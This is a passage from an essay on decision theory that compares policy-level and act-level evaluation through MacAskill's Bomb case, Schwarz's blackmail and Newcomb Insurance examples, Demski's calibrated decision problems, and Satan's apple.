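In the discussion under MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison supports the policy, but it doesn't settle what to do now, because the agent can still take Right, while the gambler has already lost. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but could walk out without paying, and the two sides disagree about whether he should pay.

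Wei Dai pointed out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees that Left is empty, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains the bomb. Someone with this policy loses \$100 only when the predictor makes a mistake, so evaluating policies leads to the choice MacAskill recommends.

The conflict arises only if the simulated agent sees a bomb, in which case an agent who sees one cannot tell whether it is the simulation. Dai notes that a selfish agent could reason that it should take Right, because Left will kill it if it is real, and its choice makes no difference to it if it is the simulation. UDT's utility function leaves out this kind of selfishness, because it doesn't mark which person in a history is the agent. Another reader replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes. Dai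 agreed, but wasn't sure how to answer an agent who had made no such commitment and now wanted to take Right.

The example also assumes an error rate that nobody could be sure of in practice. A real person who saw the bomb might suspect that the predictor put bombs in Left whatever she predicted. For someone with a $B$ of \$10 million, a prior probability of just over one in 100,000 that she does this would make taking Right the better policy as well. Some of the horror people feel at taking Left may come from doubts they are supposed to set aside. The conflict remains, though, since MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

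### Which cases to count

Schwarz (2018) had already made a similar criticism in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a blackmailer can ruin someone by revealing a secret but will keep quiet for \$1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and targets only those people. Schwarz thinks a victim should obviously pay. He writes, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

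He argues that whether followers of FDT do better depends on how one measures success. For example, suppose that ruin is as bad as losing \$1 million, and that the blackmailer wrongly targets one in ten million of the people who would refuse.

| Average loss | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Over everyone, blackmailed or not | About \$1 | \$0.10 |
| Over those the blackmailer targets | \$1 | \$1,000,000 |

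People who would refuse to pay do better overall than people who would pay, but much worse once blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly targeted more than about one refuser in a million, paying would be the better policy both overall and once blackmailed.

Replying to a reader, Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He admits he cannot prove his test is the right one. The two tests differ in whether an agent gets credit for avoiding bad situations, and inheritance assumes that the agent should get that credit.

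Schwarz also argues that an engineer could build agents that resist blackmail without changing their decision theory. An agent that takes enough pride in exposing blackmailers will refuse to pay even if it follows CDT. The advantage of being known to refuse therefore doesn't show that refusing is rational for someone who cares only about the money.

His other example, Procreation, targets a feature specific to FDT. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the father might well have had none, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT would have no children and be happier. Someone who considered only the effects of their own policy would also have no children, because their policy had no effect on their father.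 The example is therefore not an objection to policy-level evaluation in general.

### Two questions with two answers

These cases suggest that the best act and the best policy may differ without contradiction, because they are answers to different questions. MacAskill compares the dispute to one in ethics between consequentialists who judge each act by its consequences and those who judge sets of rules by their consequences, then judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. Inheritance is like the second view, with policies in place of rules.

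MacAskill instead favours *global* CDT, which judges acts, dispositions and everything else directly by expected utility. It implies that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if the game will be repeated or if others can tell what sort of person one is. Someone with the best disposition will then sometimes choose the wrong act, which MacAskill does not see as a contradiction.

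Wyeth, in *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, distinguishes three subjects. Action theory, where Wyeth places CDT, studies the best act for a decision-maker separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory studies the best policy when details of that policy may leak and affect the environment. A sequel, *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, describes agent theory as the study of how best to build an agent physically, given the limits on its computing power. Wyeth thinks that action theory suits humans, whose habits are already partly fixed, and that policy theory and agent theory are more useful for designing AI. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether CDT is better than FDT without saying what the theory is for.

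According to Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann also believes the two sides are asking different questions. UDT evaluates policies by the standard EDT applies to acts, so it isn't surprising that they give different answers.

This view explains how people can agree on all the calculations in Bomb and still disagree about what to do. But global CDT supports fewer of the policy-level recommendations than it may seem to. The predictor in Bomb is dead, so no disposition the agent could adopt now would change what is in the box. An agent deciding which disposition to have from now on should choose a disposition to take Right. Global CDT can recommend a disposition to take Left only to someone whose choice of disposition will affect the prediction.

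Demski also objects that the levels are hard to separate. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose one closer to FDT than their own. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should prescribe the best acts. MacAskill replies that a standard for success doesn't have to be a good guide to follow. A chess player wins by checkmate, but thinking only about checkmate is a poor way to play. They therefore disagree about whether a theory of rational choice has to recommend its own use. The chess example doesn't settle this, because a player can follow rules of thumb without ever knowingly making a worse move, whereas someone who takes Left can see that Right is better.

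### What an agent controls

Another objection to inheritance is that nobody chooses a whole policy at the moment of acting. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) develops this objection using Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains \$100 if an almost perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins \$25 or loses \$75, and betting that it was wrong wins \$75 or loses \$25. The table gives the total for each plan.

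| Plan | If predicted to take one box | If predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet the prediction was right | \$125 | −\$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | \$75 | \$75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | \$25 | \$25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | \$175 | −\$25 |

When it is time to bet, the agent should bet that the predictor was right. Someone who knows this, and is confident that the predictor expected them to take one box, should take one box. These two choices are the plan in the top row. But for a follower of CDT, who treats the prediction as fixed, the plan in the bottom row pays \$50 more in both columns.

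Schwarz doesn't think this is a mistake. An agent choosing a box has no direct control over the later bet, and should treat it like another person's act. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma would both do better by cooperating, but this doesn't show that either chose badly. Evaluating a plan as a single option assumes that the agent can settle every part of the plan at once, which Schwarz thinks misrepresents the choice.

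The conflict in this example comes from holding the prediction fixed, not from conditioning on data, because the agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices. Someone who assumes the prediction will match the plan expects \$125 from the top row and a loss of \$25 from the bottom one. UDT therefore recommends the same two acts as Schwarz. His point about control still counts against inheritance in Bomb, where an agent who can see the bomb controls only which box it takes.

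### A decision problem as a test of the whole procedure

In 2026 Demski replied to the view that there are simply two questions. He argues that critics describe decision problems too narrowly, as a set of beliefs and a list of available acts, which he calls a *decision-point*. This framing is natural for someone who gives advice, because the person asking already has beliefs and options. A designer has to ask what will happen when a procedure runs, including how it comes to face one decision-point rather than another.

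Demski therefore defines a decision procedure $d$ as a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem $D$ as a function from whole procedures to courses of events, possibly with some randomness. The problem may consult the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, as a predictor does. A procedure's score is its average utility:

$$V_D(d) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim D(d)}\left[U(w)\right]$$

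This definition lets us check whether a procedure's beliefs are accurate when it faces the problem. If they are, Demski calls the problem *calibrated* for that procedure. Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem a fifth of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 69% of smokers have the lesion. But if all followers of CDT smoke, only a fifth of the smokers among them will have it, so a follower of CDT who applies the general statistics to themselves has false beliefs. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a procedure by how it does with false beliefs, so he discounts such problems.

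He considers two versions of calibration. Under *observation calibration*, the agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities given what it observes. A predictor can still consult the procedure about an observation that never occurs. Under *subjective-state calibration*, the beliefs must be accurate across all occasions when the procedure is consulted, including in simulations. In transparent Newcomb, a simulated agent who seems to see a full box must allow that it may be in a simulation. This version supports agents who condition on what they see and use self-locating beliefs.

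Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, although he grants that the two versions may be equally general. Under observation calibration, the procedure with the highest average utility pays in counterfactual mugging. He concedes that UDT needs a prior, which the decision-point doesn't provide.

Calibration helps the case for taking Left most when the predictor is perfect. In that version of Bomb, an agent who would take Left never faces a real bomb, so the objection that it burns doesn't arise. But MacAskill gave the predictor a small error rate. An agent with a policy of taking Left will face a real bomb once in a trillion trillion cases, and its beliefs about the bomb will be accurate. Because this version is calibrated, Demski has to rely on the average score to defend taking Left. The average score is a good reason for a designer to build an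 agent that takes Left, but someone already facing the bomb could accept that and still deny that the average should decide what they do now.

Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not put those decisions in conflict. One way to make this precise is to reject a procedure if some other procedure would be better when judged at every decision point. By this standard, advice that leads both versions of the agent to choose \$10 in the earlier coin game is bad.

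This test doesn't require taking Left in Bomb. An agent who sees the bomb prefers a policy of taking Right, while an agent who sees an empty box prefers a policy of taking Left, so neither policy is better for both. Demski allows for this, suggesting that an agent that cares only about the real world may refuse to pay Omega, because how the coin landed is then part of what it should care about. His account is unfinished, but it makes inheritance depend on what the agent values.

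One reader objected, having the opposite intuition about the two main examples. This reader thought that the smoking lesion problem leaves room for a real choice because the correlation is imperfect. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect and honest predictor, however, an agent who sees the million cannot take both boxes, so taking both shouldn't count as an option. Another reader found a mistake in Demski's version of transparent Newcomb. Demski wrote that an agent who sees an empty box should still leave the small box. But his predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so an agent who sees an empty one should take both, as in the earlier version. The error doesn't affect the definition of a decision problem, but it shows how easily people confuse the best policy with a general habit of taking one box.

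A more basic objection is that a theory of rational choice should also cover agents with mistaken beliefs. Demski quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought decision theory should be able to advise people who are only partly rational, including those who lack self-knowledge. Barnett, who defends a policy-based theory, makes the related point in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that an AI designer may dismiss a problem the AI would never face in practice, but a theory of ideal rationality cannot be defended that way. Demski replies to Lewis that designers don't build flaws into an agent on purpose. This is persuasive about design, but it does little to help a person who already has the flaws.

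### Plans, resolve and binding

Philosophers defended versions of inheritance long before FDT. They disagreed about whether the agent must actually have made a plan and whether a plan can lose its authority when it turns out badly.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to have. He later wrote about plans instead of dispositions, and in 1994 he added that, when the time comes to act, an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Suppose a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert, and will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay \$1,000 once they reach town. By Gauthier's test, the hitchhiker should pay when they arrive, because without the plan he would be dead. In Bomb, an agent who planned to take Left and then sees the bomb should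 abandon the plan, because carrying it out is much worse than never having made it.

Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, set out in 1990, has no such exception. Like the principle of resolve described earlier, it requires the agent to follow the plan that was best at the start, even at a later point where the agent would choose differently if the problem began there. McClennen therefore rejects *separability*, the principle that earlier parts of a problem should not affect the choice among the options that remain. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes a form of separability, since under it only the payoffs still available matter. But resolve requires a plan, and in counterfactual mugging the agent has no earlier plan to follow because it first hears of the deal after the toss.

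Christopher Meacham's *cohesive* decision theory (2010) covers this case. Under this theory, the agent should do what it would have bound itself to do given its initial beliefs, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. This is close to UDT, but Meacham expresses it in terms of ordinary acts and beliefs, without supposing that an algorithm had a different output. The theory has causal and evidential versions.

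Barnett's policy-based CDT evaluates policies by their effects, as CDT does with acts. Predictors and simulations respond to the policy, so their responses count among its effects. The theory therefore does not condition on some of the agent's observations. Barnett argues that this is a virtue when an agent needs to give assurances that others can rely on.

| Theory | What it evaluates | When | Choice on seeing the bomb |
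|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier in 1994 | Plans | On adopting the plan and again on carrying it out | Right |
| Resolute choice | Plans | On adopting the plan | Left, if that was the plan |
| Cohesive theory | Complete strategies | From the agent's initial beliefs | Left |
| Policy-based CDT | The effects of policies | Before the predictor responds | Left |

Gauthier's later view is an attractive compromise for someone who would pay the driver but not take Left. It also implies refusing to pay Omega after tails, since an agent who had never planned to pay would keep the \$100. But an agent known to follow this view cannot get the \$10,000 after heads.

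### Satan's apple

All these theories assume there is a best plan. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a case where there isn't one. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. She most wants to stay, and after that to eat as much of the apple as possible.

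Suppose slice $n$ is a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the apple, eating the whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion costs 10. Whatever Eve does about the other slices, taking slice $n$ adds $2^{-n}$ to her total. One more slice never turns a finite number of slices into an infinite number, so it never causes her expulsion. If she decides about each slice separately, she will take them all and end up with $1 - 10 = -9$, whereas taking none would have been worth 0.

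This could not happen with finitely many slices. If Eve did better by taking each slice whatever she did about the others, she could start from a policy of refusing everything and change it, one slice at a time, from refusing to taking. Each change would be an improvement, so the last policy, taking everything, would be the best. With infinitely many slices, no finite number of changes reaches that policy, and it can be terrible even though every change was an improvement.

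Eve can avoid ruin by binding herself to a policy. If she takes the first $N$ slices and no others, she gets

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} 2^{-n} = 1 - 2^{-N}$$

With ten slices this is about 0.999. But eleven would be better and twelve better still, so there is no best policy to prescribe her acts, and she can't use Inheritance to choose them. She could settle for any policy that comes close enough to 1, but she would have to decide how close is enough.

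Comparing policies isn't enough if she can keep changing her mind. After ten slices, stopping at eleven is better than the policy she chose, and after eleven, stopping at twelve is better still. If she revises her policy each time, she will take every slice, just as she would if she considered only one at a time. To avoid this, she has to stop even though she can see a better policy, which requires either an outside constraint or something like McClennen's resolve.

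Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the ability to bind oneself can save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss. An agent who lacks that ability may be ruined without making an irrational choice. This fits Schwarz's view that an agent should be judged by what it controls at the time. Demski's requirement that an agent's decisions should not work against each other would instead rule out Eve's taking every slice. She wants the same things at every slice, and she would rather stop after any finite number than be expelled. But the requirement doesn't determine where she should stop, because for any stopping point there is a later one she would prefer.
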